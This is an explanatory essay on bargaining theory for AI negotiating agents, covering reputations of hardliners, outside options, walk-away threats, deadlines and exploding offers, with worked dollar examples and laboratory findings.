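The seller has a 10% chance of being a true hardliner, and the agent has a 1% chance. Without an immediate concession, the seller's reputation as a hardliner would reach 100% after 69 days and the agent's after 138. Because the agent's reputation would take longer, the agent concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.10, or 0.9. If it does not, the chance that it is a hardliner rises from 1% to 10%, the same as the seller's. The two may then both hold out for up to 69 days.

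A flexible seller gets $80 if the agent concedes at once, which happens with probability 0.9. If the agent holds out, the seller is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so it expects the $20 it would get by conceding. Its overall expected gain is therefore 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or $74. A flexible agent expects only $20, since the seller never concedes at the start. Permanent deadlock is rare because both sides are hardliners in only one case in a thousand.

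The next table varies the agent's chance of being a hardliner and keeps everything else fixed, including the seller's 10%.

| Chance that the agent is a hardliner | Who may give in at once, and how often | Expected gain of a flexible seller | Expected gain of a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Agent, always | $80 | $20 |
| 0.1% | Agent, 99% | $79.40 | $20 |
| 1% | Agent, 90% | $74 | $20 |
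| 5% | Agent, 50% | $50 | $20 |
| 10% | Neither | $20 | $20 |
| 20% | Seller, 50% | $20 | $50 |

Raising the agent's perceived chance of being a hardliner from zero to 10% costs the seller $60 but gains the agent nothing, because the money is lost to delay. The agent's principal gains only when the agent seems more likely than the seller to be a hardliner. But a modest reputation can still protect the agent by deterring the seller from taking a hard line. A seller who decides beforehand whether to take this hard line or settle for an even split at $150 gains from the hard line only if the agent's chance of being a hardliner is below 5%.

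A side can also strengthen its position by asking for less. Suppose the agent demands only half the surplus, a price of $150, and still has a 1% chance of being a true hardliner for that demand. By the formula above, the agent concedes at a rate of about 0.17 per day and the seller at about 0.07. The agent's reputation would reach 100% after 28 days and the seller's after 35. Because the seller's would take longer, the seller concedes immediately with a probability of about 37%, and the agent's expected gain rises from $20 to about $31. A smaller demand makes the agent's reputation grow faster because the seller loses more by delaying a $50 gain than a $20 one, and so will keep waiting only if the agent is more likely to concede. At these starting reputations, the agent's would reach 100% first with any demand below $60 of the surplus.

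Patience also helps. With both sides again demanding $80, the agent would be on equal terms with the seller if its discount rate were half the seller's. Being twice as patient thus makes up for being ten times less likely to be a hardliner, because reputations affect the outcome only through their logarithms. The patience that matters here depends on how much the principal loses from delay, not on the software's ability to wait indefinitely.

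### A side known to be flexible

If the agent's chance of being a hardliner falls to zero, it gives in immediately and the seller gets everything it demands. A flexible seller can also choose which kind of hardliner to imitate, so if a few real hardliners insist on $95, it can too. Abreu and Gul prove that as one side's probability of being a hardliner goes to zero, the other side's expected gain approaches the largest demand that any of its own hardliners would make.

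Roger Myerson had already reached the central part of this result in a 1991 textbook. Suppose the buyer is known to be flexible and the seller may be a hardliner. The buyer refuses the seller's demand only if it hopes the seller will soon soften. Each time the seller doesn't, the buyer must consider it more likely that the seller is a hardliner. This cannot continue forever, so the buyer must give in by some latest date. Shortly before that date, a flexible seller would not soften, since it need only hold out a little longer to get its full demand. The buyer therefore has no reason to wait for the last few days and should give in earlier. The same argument applies to the earlier date, and so on back to the beginning. With frequent offers, the delay shrinks to almost nothing, and the seller gets nearly its full demand even if it loses more from waiting than the buyer does.

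This also explains why a small concession hurts the agent so much in the model. An agent that raises its offer from $120 to $125 has shown that it is flexible, while the seller may still be a hardliner, which puts the agent in the position of Myerson's buyer.

Flexibility does no such damage if both sides are about equally likely to be flexible. In *Lecture 7* (Pei, 2023), the model gives roughly the same division as Rubinstein's if offers are frequent, hardliners are rare but comparably likely on both sides, and there are hardliners with many different demands. Two equally patient sides then split the surplus about evenly. For example, suppose each side has a one in 10,000 chance of being a hardliner, the seller demands $80 and the buyer demands $60. The seller concedes at once with a probability of 99%, because its more extreme demand makes its reputation grow half as fast as the buyer's.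 Both sides therefore have a reason to ask for no more than about half.

### Whether a public AI model is in that position

In the model, z is what the other side believes before the talks begin. A person who haggles over one house in ten years leaves little evidence for such a belief. But if the buyer uses a language model that anyone can rent, a seller who knows which one can put it in the buyer's role, run thousands of private rehearsals, and count how often it holds out to the end. If it gives in in all 3,000 of 3,000 rehearsals, the seller can be 95% confident that it holds out less than 0.1% of the time. In the example, an agent with a reputation of 0.1% concedes immediately 99% of the time. The buyer's agent can't rehearse against a human seller this way, so the seller's reputation stays at 10%.

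However, the seller rehearses against a model, while the agent it meets also has private instructions from a principal. Suppose one principal in 20 tells the agent to insist on a price of $120 and never move. If the model always obeyed, the seller would have a 5% chance of meeting a hardliner, and taking a hard line would earn it no more than an even split would. If the model obeyed to the end only one time in five, the chance would be 1%, and the seller could expect $74 from a hard line. The seller can find out which case is closer to the truth by giving the model tough instructions in rehearsal and seeing whether it still follows them under pressure. Testing therefore helps an agent if it reliably follows instructions and hurts it if it gives way.

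Everyone who uses the same model shares its reputation to some extent. If the model is known to give in under pressure, a principal who wants a hardliner will have trouble convincing the other side that the agent will hold firm. Conversely, strict instructions written by other users can give the model a reputation for firmness, which benefits even a principal who would happily compromise.

How an agent gives in also matters. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Wolitzky about bargainers who act like hardliners for a long time and then accept any offer. If these bargainers are more common than true hardliners, the other side does best to wait until they give in. In rare cases, the agents that Deng and colleagues tested gave in in a similar way.

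Sanktjohanser (2022) points out in *Optimally Stubborn* that an employee sent to deliver a demand could be a true hardliner in Abreu and Gul's sense if the manager left no room to negotiate and the employee could not report back before the two sides agreed. Few AI agents are cut off from their principals in this way.

If both sides use public AI models, each can rehearse against the other's, so neither has the human seller's one-sided advantage. The bargaining model then points back towards an even split, provided that the two AI models are about equally likely to hold firm. If one were more likely to hold firm, it would have the advantage, even if both almost always gave way.

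### Hardliners who choose their demands

Abreu and Gul's hardliners do not choose their demands, whereas a principal who writes "never go above $120" picks the number and can foresee what will happen if the other side is equally rigid. Political leaders do something similar when they announce positions they could not abandon without being punished at home. Sanktjohanser (2025), in a revised version of *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations. The paper lets hardliners choose their opening demand, after which they cannot concede, and finds that with this small change Abreu and Gul's model no longer gives a clear prediction.

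When hardliners are rare, almost any outcome becomes possible, from an efficient even split to delays that waste nearly the whole surplus. In one of Sanktjohanser's examples, each side has a 10% chance of being a hardliner. Both types choose at random between demanding a third of the surplus and demanding four-fifths, but flexible parties make the larger demand about 62% of the time and hardliners about 77%. If the two sides make different demands, the one demanding more has about a 72% chance of conceding at once. A flexible party expects about 37% of the surplus and a hardliner about 36%. An immediate even split would give each side 50%.

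Neither side deviates from this wasteful pattern, because anyone who makes an unexpected demand loses all credibility as a hardliner, and the opponent then refuses to give in to it. The pattern depends mainly on these beliefs. Sanktjohanser shows that if bargainers must always allow some chance that an unexpected demand comes from a hardliner, the only symmetric equilibrium left in which both types make the same demands is for everyone to ask for half. If some hardliners are of Abreu and Gul's kind and always demand exactly half, the even split also returns as hardliners become very rare.

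In another of the paper's examples, half of all bargainers are hardliners, who ask for only a third, while the flexible parties ask for four-fifths. A flexible party that faces a demand for a third concedes immediately. Hardliners ask for less because two of them with clashing demands end up with nothing, whereas a flexible party can always back down. In this case, an AI agent that took a demand for four-fifths as the mark of a hardliner would be mistaking a flexible party for one.

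When nearly everyone is a hardliner, the two sides in these symmetric equilibria either agree immediately to an even split or hold out so long that neither gets anything of value.

The claim that a flexible agent must surrender at once to hardliners is most convincing when a rule or an absent superior has fixed their demand in advance. It is weaker when the demand is a strategic choice, because the agent then has to consider what kind of party would choose it.

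### How well anyone can know z

Abreu and Gul assume that both sides know all the probabilities and that each knows the other knows them. Fanning and Wolitzky acknowledge that real bargainers may not know precisely how likely their opponents are to be committed to various positions. If the seller and the agent in the $80 example each think they have the stronger reputation, each will expect the other to give in first, and they may wait for weeks.

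Wolitzky's model shows how much the result depends on this assumption. A party announces its demands and then becomes committed to them with probability z, and the other side may hold any belief consistent with rational behaviour. The party is then guaranteed only 1/(1 − ln z) of the surplus from an uncommitted opponent. For z = 10%, that is about $30 of the $100, compared with the $74 the seller expected in the worked example. For z = 1%, it is about $18. Even a tiny chance of being a hardliner is therefore worth something, but most of the seller's $74 depends on the agent drawing exactly the right conclusions.

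The timing of commitment also matters. In a variant by Kambe, both sides start out flexible and may become committed only after making their demands. With the same probabilities of 10% and 1% and equal patience, they make compatible demands at the start, which give the seller about $67 and the agent about $33, considerably more than $20.

A hardliner might also accept less than it demands. Abreu and Gul note that their result may fail if some hardliners who demand a certain share would accept 80% of it. If a seller demands $80 but would take $64, the agent has a reason to offer $64, and the exact order of offers can then affect the outcome.

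Evidence from eBay suggests that hardliners are not especially rare. Sanktjohanser cites a 2020 study by Backus and colleagues of bargaining on the site, where a significant portion of negotiations ended without agreement after a delay. This is hard to explain if there are almost no hardliners. The mathematics is neatest when hardliners are almost absent, but that case may not describe the sellers an agent will meet. A good outside option can also change the model's predictions by removing the incentive to imitate a hardliner.

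### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the most direct test, in *Bargaining and Reputation*. They created true hardliners by programming computers to insist on a fixed demand. Each participant bargained with either another person or a computer, without knowing which. Both sides made a demand at the same time, and if the demands were incompatible, they waited until one side conceded. In a control version, everyone knew that all the opponents were people.

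Participants made the computers' demands more often when computers were present, which suggests that they saw an advantage in being mistaken for one. This fits Abreu and Gul's model, which centers on such imitation. But Fanning and Wolitzky note that many participants still asked for an equal split, and that standoffs lasted longer than the model predicted.

Embrey and colleagues also found signs of "complementary types", bargainers who ask only for what a hardliner would leave them. Fanning and Wolitzky discuss a possible explanation, an evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi in which successful ways of bargaining spread and thinking strategically slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff. In this model, hardliners who demand 80% can survive in the long run only if the population also includes people who demand just 20%. An AI agent that always asked for the smaller share would give hardliners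 what they demand and so help them survive.

Other experiments suggest that hardliners are most believable when they insist on something fair. In a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, pairs of participants divided the chances of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chances equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around either an equal split or a 75% chance for the person with the smaller prize, which equalised their expected winnings. Fanning and Wolitzky suggest that such ideas of fairness may explain why people refuse to concede.

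Fanning and Kloosterman (2019) tested the one-sided case, in which only one participant could make offers but could keep making them indefinitely. Myerson's argument implies that if the recipient may be someone who insists on half, the proposer should offer half immediately. The results were close to this prediction, even though the proposers had all the formal power. Divisions were less equal in ordinary ultimatum games, where the proposer makes a single offer and both get nothing if the recipient refuses it.

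## Threats to walk away

A walk-away threat is a statement that one side will end the talks unless a demand is met. In a contest of waiting, either side can still give in tomorrow, but a walk-away threat takes away that chance. The party that hears it has to judge whether the other side would really leave.

In Schelling's terms, a seller who says "$180 or I leave" is giving a warning if it has a better offer elsewhere and making a threat if it would leave at a loss. The seller may also plan to walk out and wait for the buyer to call it back. Only the warning is credible without some form of commitment.

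A seller risks little by walking out in the hope of being called back if it can return later. Suppose that in the $100 sale the two sides are close to agreeing on $150, which would give each $50, and the seller walks out, demanding $180. If it can come back a few days later and still sell at $150, and the delay costs it $5, walking out is worthwhile when the chance of a call at $180 is above one in seven. If leaving is final and the seller has no other buyer, that chance must be above five in eight. A walk-out that the seller can reverse is therefore weak evidence that it would rather lose the sale than accept $150. A buyer's agent that calls back within the hour and offers $180 gives up $30 without learning whether the seller would have returned to accept $150.

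### What an alternative is worth in the talks

Suppose the seller does have another buyer, who has offered $130. It would gain $30 by leaving. Economists have often treated such an alternative as money the seller already holds, and divided only what is left. The seller then gets its $30 plus half of the remaining $70, for a total gain of $65 and a price of $165.

Considering what the seller would do if the agent refused to pay more than $150 gives a different answer. At that price the seller gains $50, which is $20 more than it would get by leaving, so the agent can ignore the threat and the price stays at $150. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative changes the deal only if it is better than what its holder would get by bargaining without it. If the rival buyer had offered $170, the seller would leave rather than accept $150, and the agent would have to pay $170, not the $185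 that splitting the remainder would give.

The principle follows from Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. A seller who receives an offer compares it with the better of leaving now and waiting to make its own offer. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth about $47 to the seller. An alternative worth $30 therefore doesn't change the least the seller will accept, but one worth $70 raises it from $47 to $70.

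Splitting the remainder is right when a party collects its alternative income during the talks. If the seller could rent the item out during the dispute, and the rent was worth $30 in all, delay would hurt the seller less and it could hold out for about $65. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, studied bargainers who can help or harm each other during the talks. When hardliners are rare, their model leads to a division based on what each side would receive if the dispute continued. An agent therefore needs to know whether the other side can benefit from its alternative while negotiating or must stop negotiating to take it.

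*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other in the laboratory. Participants could take their alternative only when responding to an offer, and doing so left the proposer with nothing. The outside-option principle predicted the results better than the conventional method of splitting the remainder. An agent that uses the conventional method would overpay by $15 whenever a seller mentioned a rival bid of $130.

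More recent results are more mixed. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Oslo, who divided 80 units and had alternatives worth either 20 or 60. When both had 20, the responder got about 47% of the total. When the responder had 60 and the proposer 20, the responder got about 70%, slightly less than the 75% available by leaving. Both results fit the outside-option principle, but they also fit splitting the remainder, which predicts 50% and 75% for these pairs. Neither rule fits the reverse pairing. A proposer with 60 facing a responder with 20 should have kept about 75%, yet responders still received between 42% and 52%. Proposers had to wait a round before they could use their alternative, and a strong one helped them much less than it helped responders.

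Sloof (2005) studied this difference in timing. If only the party receiving an offer can leave, the other party can safely ignore some threats and keep bargaining. If the party making the offer can also leave as soon as the other side refuses, the first proposer has much more power in theory, because the responder can no longer count on making a counteroffer. Sloof's experiment confirmed the predictions once the analysis allowed for participants who disliked unequal shares. For AI agents, a trading platform's rules could determine when each side can leave, for example by giving the buyer one reply before the seller can close the conversation.

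The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993), which varied players' alternatives, their patience, the risk of a sudden end to the talks, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an alternative demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Behavior still tended to shift in the predicted direction when conditions changed, so the principle is better at predicting which way an alternative moves the price than by how much.

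### How an alternative can disarm a hardliner

If the buyer's agent has the alternative instead, such as a second seller offering the same item for $170, it can gain $30 by leaving. This doesn't change the outcome between two flexible parties, since the agent would get about $50 anyway. It matters a great deal against a hardliner, who may offer the agent a deal worth less than $30.

Suppose some sellers are true hardliners who insist on $180, which leaves the agent $20, and a flexible seller considers imitating them. The agent leaves if it concludes that the seller is a hardliner, because leaving is worth $30, and waits for a better price if it concludes that the seller is flexible. It has no reason to pay $180 in either case, so the imitator gains nothing. Flexible sellers therefore stop demanding $180, and the agent can leave at once when a seller still demands it, because that seller must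 be a hardliner.

*On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) proved that if each side prefers leaving to accepting the other's inflexible demand, there is only one equilibrium, in which each flexible party reveals itself as soon as possible. Much the same holds if only one party has an alternative, or if the alternatives become available later. In the earlier example without alternatives, a seller who might be a hardliner could expect $74 from an agent that almost certainly was not one. An alternative worth $30 is enough to remove that advantage, even though it would not change the price between two ordinary bargainers.

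The result holds only if the hardliner offers the agent less than its alternative. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that Compte and Jehiel considered only hardliners of this kind. A seller who insists on $165 leaves the agent $35, which the agent prefers to the $30 it would get by buying elsewhere, so other sellers can still gain by imitating this one. The agent's alternative therefore limits the demands worth imitating to about $70 of the $100, and each dollar added to the alternative lowers that limit by a dollar.

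Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested the idea with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. The students took turns making offers on how to split a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some sessions they had a one-in-four chance of meeting a computer programmed to insist on 70%. In half of these sessions, either side could end the talks, and each then received a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30% a student would get by accepting the computer's demand.

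The share of students' opening demands that copied the computer's 70% fell from 45% without the exit to 13% with it, and the average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. The exit had no such effect on demands when there were no computers to imitate, and about one opening demand in ten was above two-thirds with or without it. Heggedal and colleagues think that imitation requires a shared idea of what a hardliner looks like, which the computers supplied.

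The exit reduced the students' losses from delay, but they used it too often for it to make them richer as a group. In the sessions with computers and exits, responders left immediately in 18% of the matches between two people. The demands they rejected by leaving averaged 65%, so accepting would have given them about 35%, slightly more than the third they got by leaving. In the sessions without computers, the average demand was 61%, so the typical loss was larger. Heggedal and colleagues attribute these exits mostly to a dislike of unequal shares, since leaving gave both sides the same amount. Some students therefore carried out a threat at a loss, usually a small one, without any contract or audience to hold them to it.

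An alternative protects its holder less well when the other side cannot see it. Suppose the seller knows that the item is worth $200 to the buyer, but knows only that the buyer's alternative is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. In Fanning's model, with many possible kinds of hardliner, all of them rare, the seller asks for about $150. Buyers with alternatives worth less than $50 accept and the rest leave, so the seller earns $25 on average. If the seller knew that a buyer could gain $70 elsewhere, it would offer a price of about $130 to keep the sale. When the alternative is hidden, that buyer leaves and still gets its $70, but the seller loses a profitable sale.

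An alternative can even harm the party that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the item. Buyers who value it little normally show this by taking longer to respond. If the seller can sell on the open market instead, a slow buyer risks losing the item, so slowness becomes a less useful signal. Eager buyers then have a reason to sometimes delay accepting, and the seller ends up worse off.

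### Demands with an exit date

In Compte and Jehiel's result, the freedom to leave protects bargainers against hardliners, but Özyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, shows how hardliners can also use it to press their demands. In this model, a bargainer makes a demand and threatens to leave by a certain date unless the other side accepts. Some bargainers are committed to both the demand and the threat, and flexible ones can imitate them. When one party can set such a deadline for itself, the model has a single, efficient outcome, and bargaining power shifts towards the party that can influence the date.

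The $100 sale suggests why an exit date helps the seller. Suppose the seller and the agent each demand $80 of the surplus, and neither has an alternative. In the ordinary waiting contest, the seller's reputation must reach 100% before the last flexible agent gives in. With an exit date, the agent can take $20 just before the date or wait to see whether the seller leaves. Waiting brings the agent nothing if the seller leaves and $80 if the seller stays, because a seller who stays past its own date has shown that it was bluffing and will have to give in. The agent therefore does better to take the $20 once it is more than 75% sure that the seller will leave.

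The two models reach different conclusions because a breakdown hurts different parties in each. In Compte and Jehiel's model, the party facing an extreme demand would rather leave than accept it, so it has no reason to fear the end of the talks. An exit date puts pressure on a party that would rather accept the demand than lose the deal. If the agent could buy from the second seller at $170, it would have no reason to care that the first seller planned to leave on Friday unless paid $180. If the first seller wanted $165 by Friday, the date would matter, because missing it would mean paying $5 more to the second seller.

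### Deciding whether to call the bluff

Take one such threat with no second seller. The seller demands $180 and threatens to leave at once, but would settle at $150 if it is bluffing. As with the $190 demand earlier, the agent weighs a sure gain, here $20, against a chance of $50. If q is the probability that the threat is real, refusing is better when

50 × (1 − q) > 20

which means when q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5, for example, refusing is worth $25 on average, even though it loses the whole deal half the time. The calculation covers a single encounter. An agent that will meet many sellers has a further reason to refuse, since giving in encourages more threats.

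If the agent adds a value b to any agreement, it compares (50 + b)(1 − q) with 20 + b and refuses only if q is below 30/(50 + b). This threshold falls to 37.5% with b = $30 and to 20% with b = $100. An agent with the $30 bonus gives in at q = 0.5, which costs its principal $5 on average. The loss is hard to spot in any one negotiation because nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had refused.

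If the principal has an alternative worth w, it gets w instead of nothing when the threat is real. If w is under $20, refusing is then better when q is below 30/(50 − w). The bluffing seller still settles at $150, because by the outside-option principle a small alternative does not improve that price. The table compares an ordinary agent with two that are agreement-seeking in different ways.

| Agent's gain elsewhere if the talks end | Ordinary agent accepts $180 if the threat is real with probability above | Agent that adds $30 to any deal, here or elsewhere | Agent that subtracts $30 for ending the talks |
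|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $10 | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| $20 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $30 | Never accepts | Never accepts | 60% |

Even a modest alternative makes an ordinary agent much less likely to give in to a threat to walk away, and the threat stops working once the alternative is worth $20. An agent averse to ending talks needs a $30 alternative to behave like an ordinary agent with none. These figures also assume that the second seller will wait. If there is an even chance that a $30 alternative will be gone by the time the first seller leaves, the agent should value it at $15, which puts the ordinary agent's threshold at about 86%.

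### Evidence that a threat is real

Estimating q is the hard part. Suppose one seller in five would leave rather than accept less than $180. If making a threat carries no penalty and sometimes works, the other four will make the same threat in the same words, so hearing it should leave the agent's estimate at 20%. The wording can help only if bluffers find it harder to produce than sellers who would leave.

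A bluffer might find it harder to produce a document than to claim a rival bid. Suppose a seller with a real rival bid can show proof of it 80% of the time, while a bluffer can forge it convincingly 10% of the time. Proof then raises the agent's estimate that the bid is real from 20% to 67%, enough to change its decision. If the seller cannot show proof, the estimate falls to about 5%. An agent can often get this information by asking, and should do so before deciding.

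The amount of the rival bid also matters. A genuine bid of $130 doesn't support a threat to leave over $180, since the seller would still lose $20 by turning down $150. A genuine bid of $170 does make it rational to leave at $150, but it justifies a price of only $170. The agent then does better to match the bid, or beat it by a dollar, than to accept the demand or insist on $150. An employer follows the same rule when it gives a raise only to an employee with a written job offer, and only enough to match that offer.

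If the seller has no better bid, the agent should look for reasons the seller would walk away even at a loss, such as a mandate it cannot change or other buyers who will see the final price. The seller's past sales would be especially useful, because they would show whether its "final" prices had later come down. Without such evidence, an extreme demand may well come from someone imitating a hardliner. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, an estimated 10% to 13% of the students were true hardliners, but 45% opened with the computer's demand when nobody could leave. Roughly three-quarters of the students who made that demand were therefore imitating. They were holding out rather than threatening to leave, so the figure is only a rough guide to walk-away threats.

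People's feelings about their alternatives can also make them leave when they could expect to gain more by staying. In sessions run by Brekke and colleagues, responders took their alternative in 41% of matches when participants had earned the better alternatives by doing well at a decoding task, and in 26% when the alternatives were assigned at random. The theory predicts that they would hardly ever leave. Brekke and colleagues suggest that earning an alternative may make people feel entitled to use it. A seller who spent weeks finding another buyer may therefore be more likely to walk away than one who received an unsolicited bid for the same amount.

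The agent's reply also affects q. If the agent answers the demand for $180 with an offer of $105, a seller with no other buyer gives up only $5 by leaving, and the students in Oslo and Copenhagen often gave up small amounts to avoid an unequal deal. If it offers $150, leaving costs the seller $50. The students left less often as the proposed division became more even. The calculation that favors refusing $180 therefore assumes a reasonable counteroffer, since a low one could make a seller who was bluffing actually leave.

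## Deadlines and exploding offers

If a market trader packs up at five o'clock, the trader and a customer haggling at the stall share a deadline, and both lose if they haven't agreed by then. An exploding offer puts time pressure only on the person who receives it. If the trader announces at noon that a price of $140 is good for ten minutes, the stall stays open all afternoon, but the customer loses the chance to check the next stall and come back for that price.

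Either kind of time limit can be real, like a ship's departure that neither side can postpone, or artificial, like one that a seller invents and can usually drop. When a walk-away threat comes with an exit date, that date is artificial unless the party that set it has bound itself to keep it.

### The value of the last word

In theory, whoever makes the last offer before a deadline gets nearly all of the surplus. Suppose talks over the $100 surplus must end at five, and the seller asks for $199 so late that the buyer's agent has time only to accept or refuse. The agent accepts, because a $1 gain is better than nothing. If the agent makes the last offer instead, it proposes $101, and a seller who cares only about money accepts for the same reason.

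Each side therefore has a reason to hold back, since an early offer leaves the other side time to reply. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) traces this idea to a 1993 model by Ma and Manove. It would explain why agreements cluster near the deadline. In one sample of civil lawsuits, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. In 1988, Roth and two other colleagues reported that this clustering was far more stable in laboratory bargaining than the terms people agreed on.

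A seller in a strong position may also delay to prove it, because a weaker seller has more to fear from running out of time. Commitment can cause delay too. In a model by Fershtman and Seidmann, anyone who rejects an offer cannot accept a worse one later, so a buyer that turns down a price of $150 can no longer agree to $160. Both sides then put off agreement until the deadline.

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to measure how much a bargainer gains from having the final say. Adding a deadline to the game should reverse the outcome. A proposer offered a responder some of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. After a rejection, the proposer had to offer at least one more token or end the game with nothing for either of them. Without a deadline, a responder who cares only about money should hold out for 24 tokens, since the proposer would prefer one token to none. With a deadline, the proposer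 can wait until the last second and offer a single token.

The 96 participants, mostly students in the Boston area, played 25 games each. In the last two rows of the table, a failed game counts as zero for both players.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average share when they agreed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games that ended in agreement | 87% | 80% | 78% |
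| Proposer's average earnings per game | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average earnings per game | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The deadline moved the split in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. With a one-minute limit, responders earned about three and a half fewer tokens per game, while proposers earned only about one more. The difference was lost in games that ended without a deal. Proposers clearly used the deadline, as 87.5% of the agreements in the one-minute games came in the last ten seconds.

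Having the last word helped proposers more in another version of the game, where they could abandon the first responder and bargain with a second. The average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute deadline, falling to 7.1 in the last five games, once people had experience.

Shortening a deadline may prevent deals more than it changes their terms. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment in which first proposals, concessions and settlements were much the same at different levels of time pressure. But negotiations failed more often when the pressure was higher, especially between pairs whose opening proposals conflicted most.

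### Why one side's deadline burdens both

If a buyer's agent acts for a principal who has no use for the item after Friday, the seller's chance of a sale also ends on Friday. Don Moore, whose 2000 doctoral dissertation asked when negotiators should want an opponent to know about their time pressure, found that a shared deadline burdens both sides. If the agent hides its deadline as a weakness, the seller may hold out for $170 until Saturday, expecting to keep haggling, and lose a sale that it would gladly have made at $150.

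A deadline after which the deal is worthless puts pressure on both sides, while a cost of delay may put pressure on only one. If the buyer loses $10 for every day without the item and the seller loses nothing, Rubinstein's model predicts a higher price. The buyer's agent should therefore be more willing to reveal a deadline than a daily loss. Revealing the deadline is still risky, because the seller then knows when to send a last-minute demand. Whether the seller can exploit this may depend on a trading platform's rule about whose message can arrive last.

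### How an exploding offer deters search

A seller who makes an exploding offer takes advantage of what the recipient doesn't yet know. Suppose the seller asks for $140 today, which would gain the principal $60. Tomorrow the agent will receive a rival quote that is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the principal. If the seller leaves the offer open, the agent can wait and take the better of the two. There is a 60% chance that the rival quote is worth less than $60, in which case the agent accepts the first offer, and a 40% chance that it is worth more, $80 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80, or $68 on average.

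If the offer expires tonight, the agent must choose between a sure $60 and a rival quote worth $50 on average. It takes the $60, and the principal loses the $8 that comparing the two offers would have been worth.

The seller can also raise the price to $150, because an agent whose only alternative is worth $50 will accept any exploding offer that leaves it at least that much. The sale is then certain and earns the seller $50. An open offer at $150 would earn only $25 on average, because the rival would be cheaper half the time. No other open price would earn more.

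In *Search Deterrence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2013) analyse this tactic and two milder ones, a discount for buying at once and a deposit for the right to buy later. They collect examples from people who worked undercover in sales. A vacuum-cleaner company told trainees to say company policy forbade a second visit to the same family. A kitchen installer asked undecided customers for £50 "to hold the price".

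A seller who makes an exploding offer loses any customer who would have looked elsewhere, found nothing better and returned. Suppose one buyer in 20 values the item at $200 and the rest value it at $140. An exploding offer at $150 sells only to the buyers with the higher valuation and loses the rest for good, for an average profit of $2.50 per buyer. To make the others buy at once, the seller would have to charge less than the item cost. An open offer at $121 brings back enough of them to raise the average profit to about $4.60. Armstrong and Zhou show that exploding offers raise profit if the demand curve is concave, which roughly means that few buyers drop out as the price first rises and more do so later. Buy-now discounts and deposits raise profit under weaker conditions.

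The worst offer a recipient will accept depends on what it expects to find elsewhere and on its own traits. The next table shows variations on the original example, in which the agent expects one rival quote tomorrow.

| Change to the example | Least gain the agent accepts today | Highest price it pays today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $150 |
| Three rivals will quote | $75 | $125 |
| Getting the rival quote costs $5 | $45 | $155 |
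| The rival quotes only half the time | $25 | $175 |
| The agent counts a gain tomorrow at half its value | $25 | $175 |
| The rival quotes only half the time, and the agent adds $30 to any deal | $10 | $190 |

A $30 bonus for agreement again cancels out when a rival is certain to quote, because the agent gets the bonus whether it accepts this offer or takes the rival's. The bonus becomes expensive when refusing might leave the agent with no deal. Impatience is expensive in both cases.

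AI agents should be good at resisting exploding offers, since they can ask many sellers for quotes in seconds. If the quotes arrive before the offer lapses, the deadline doesn't prevent the agent from comparing alternatives. The tactic remains effective when alternatives take time to appear, as with job offers, building work or custom orders.

Sellers can lose when they all make exploding offers. In Armstrong and Zhou's case of two competing sellers, both usually earn less than they would with open offers, while buyers pay more for products that suit them less. Akin and Platt, in *Exploding versus Recallable Offers*, reach a more favourable conclusion for buyers who must buy by a deadline. If quotes arrive often enough, a seller who wants an immediate yes must offer a price low enough to end the search. In some of these markets, banning open offers would benefit consumers, whereas banning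 exploding offers would raise the combined welfare of buyers and sellers. An exploding offer therefore does not necessarily mean a bad price, and the agent still has to compare it with what it could expect from searching further.

### Offers that come back

Many exploding offers remain available after they are supposed to lapse. *Commitment and Cheap Talk in Search Deterrence* (Pan and Zhao, 2019), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment that varied whether sellers could bind themselves to the terms they announced. When they could, exploding offers deterred further search more effectively than buy-now discounts, although in theory the two should have worked equally well. When they could not, most sellers in the exploding-offer game said their offer would lapse and then reopened it. Their announcements still influenced buyers, though less than binding ones did.

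The agent can treat the claim as it would treat a threat to walk away. Let q be the probability that the $140 offer really lapses. Refusing is worth $50 if it does and $68 if it doesn't, so refusing beats the sure $60 when

68 − 18q > 60

which means when q is below about 44%. The threshold is lower than the 60% that applied to the seller's threat to leave over $180, since here the agent would be giving up a good offer for a modest improvement.

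This assumes that the price will be the same when the agent returns. Armstrong and Zhou point out that a customer who returns reveals that the search went badly. A seller who has made no binding promise can then raise the price. If buying from the seller tomorrow would gain the principal r dollars, waiting is worth 50 + r²/200 dollars. With r at 60, this gives the $68 above, but with r at 40 it gives $58, less than the agent could have had by accepting at once. A price rise of a little over $15 for returning customers is enough to make searching worse than accepting at once.

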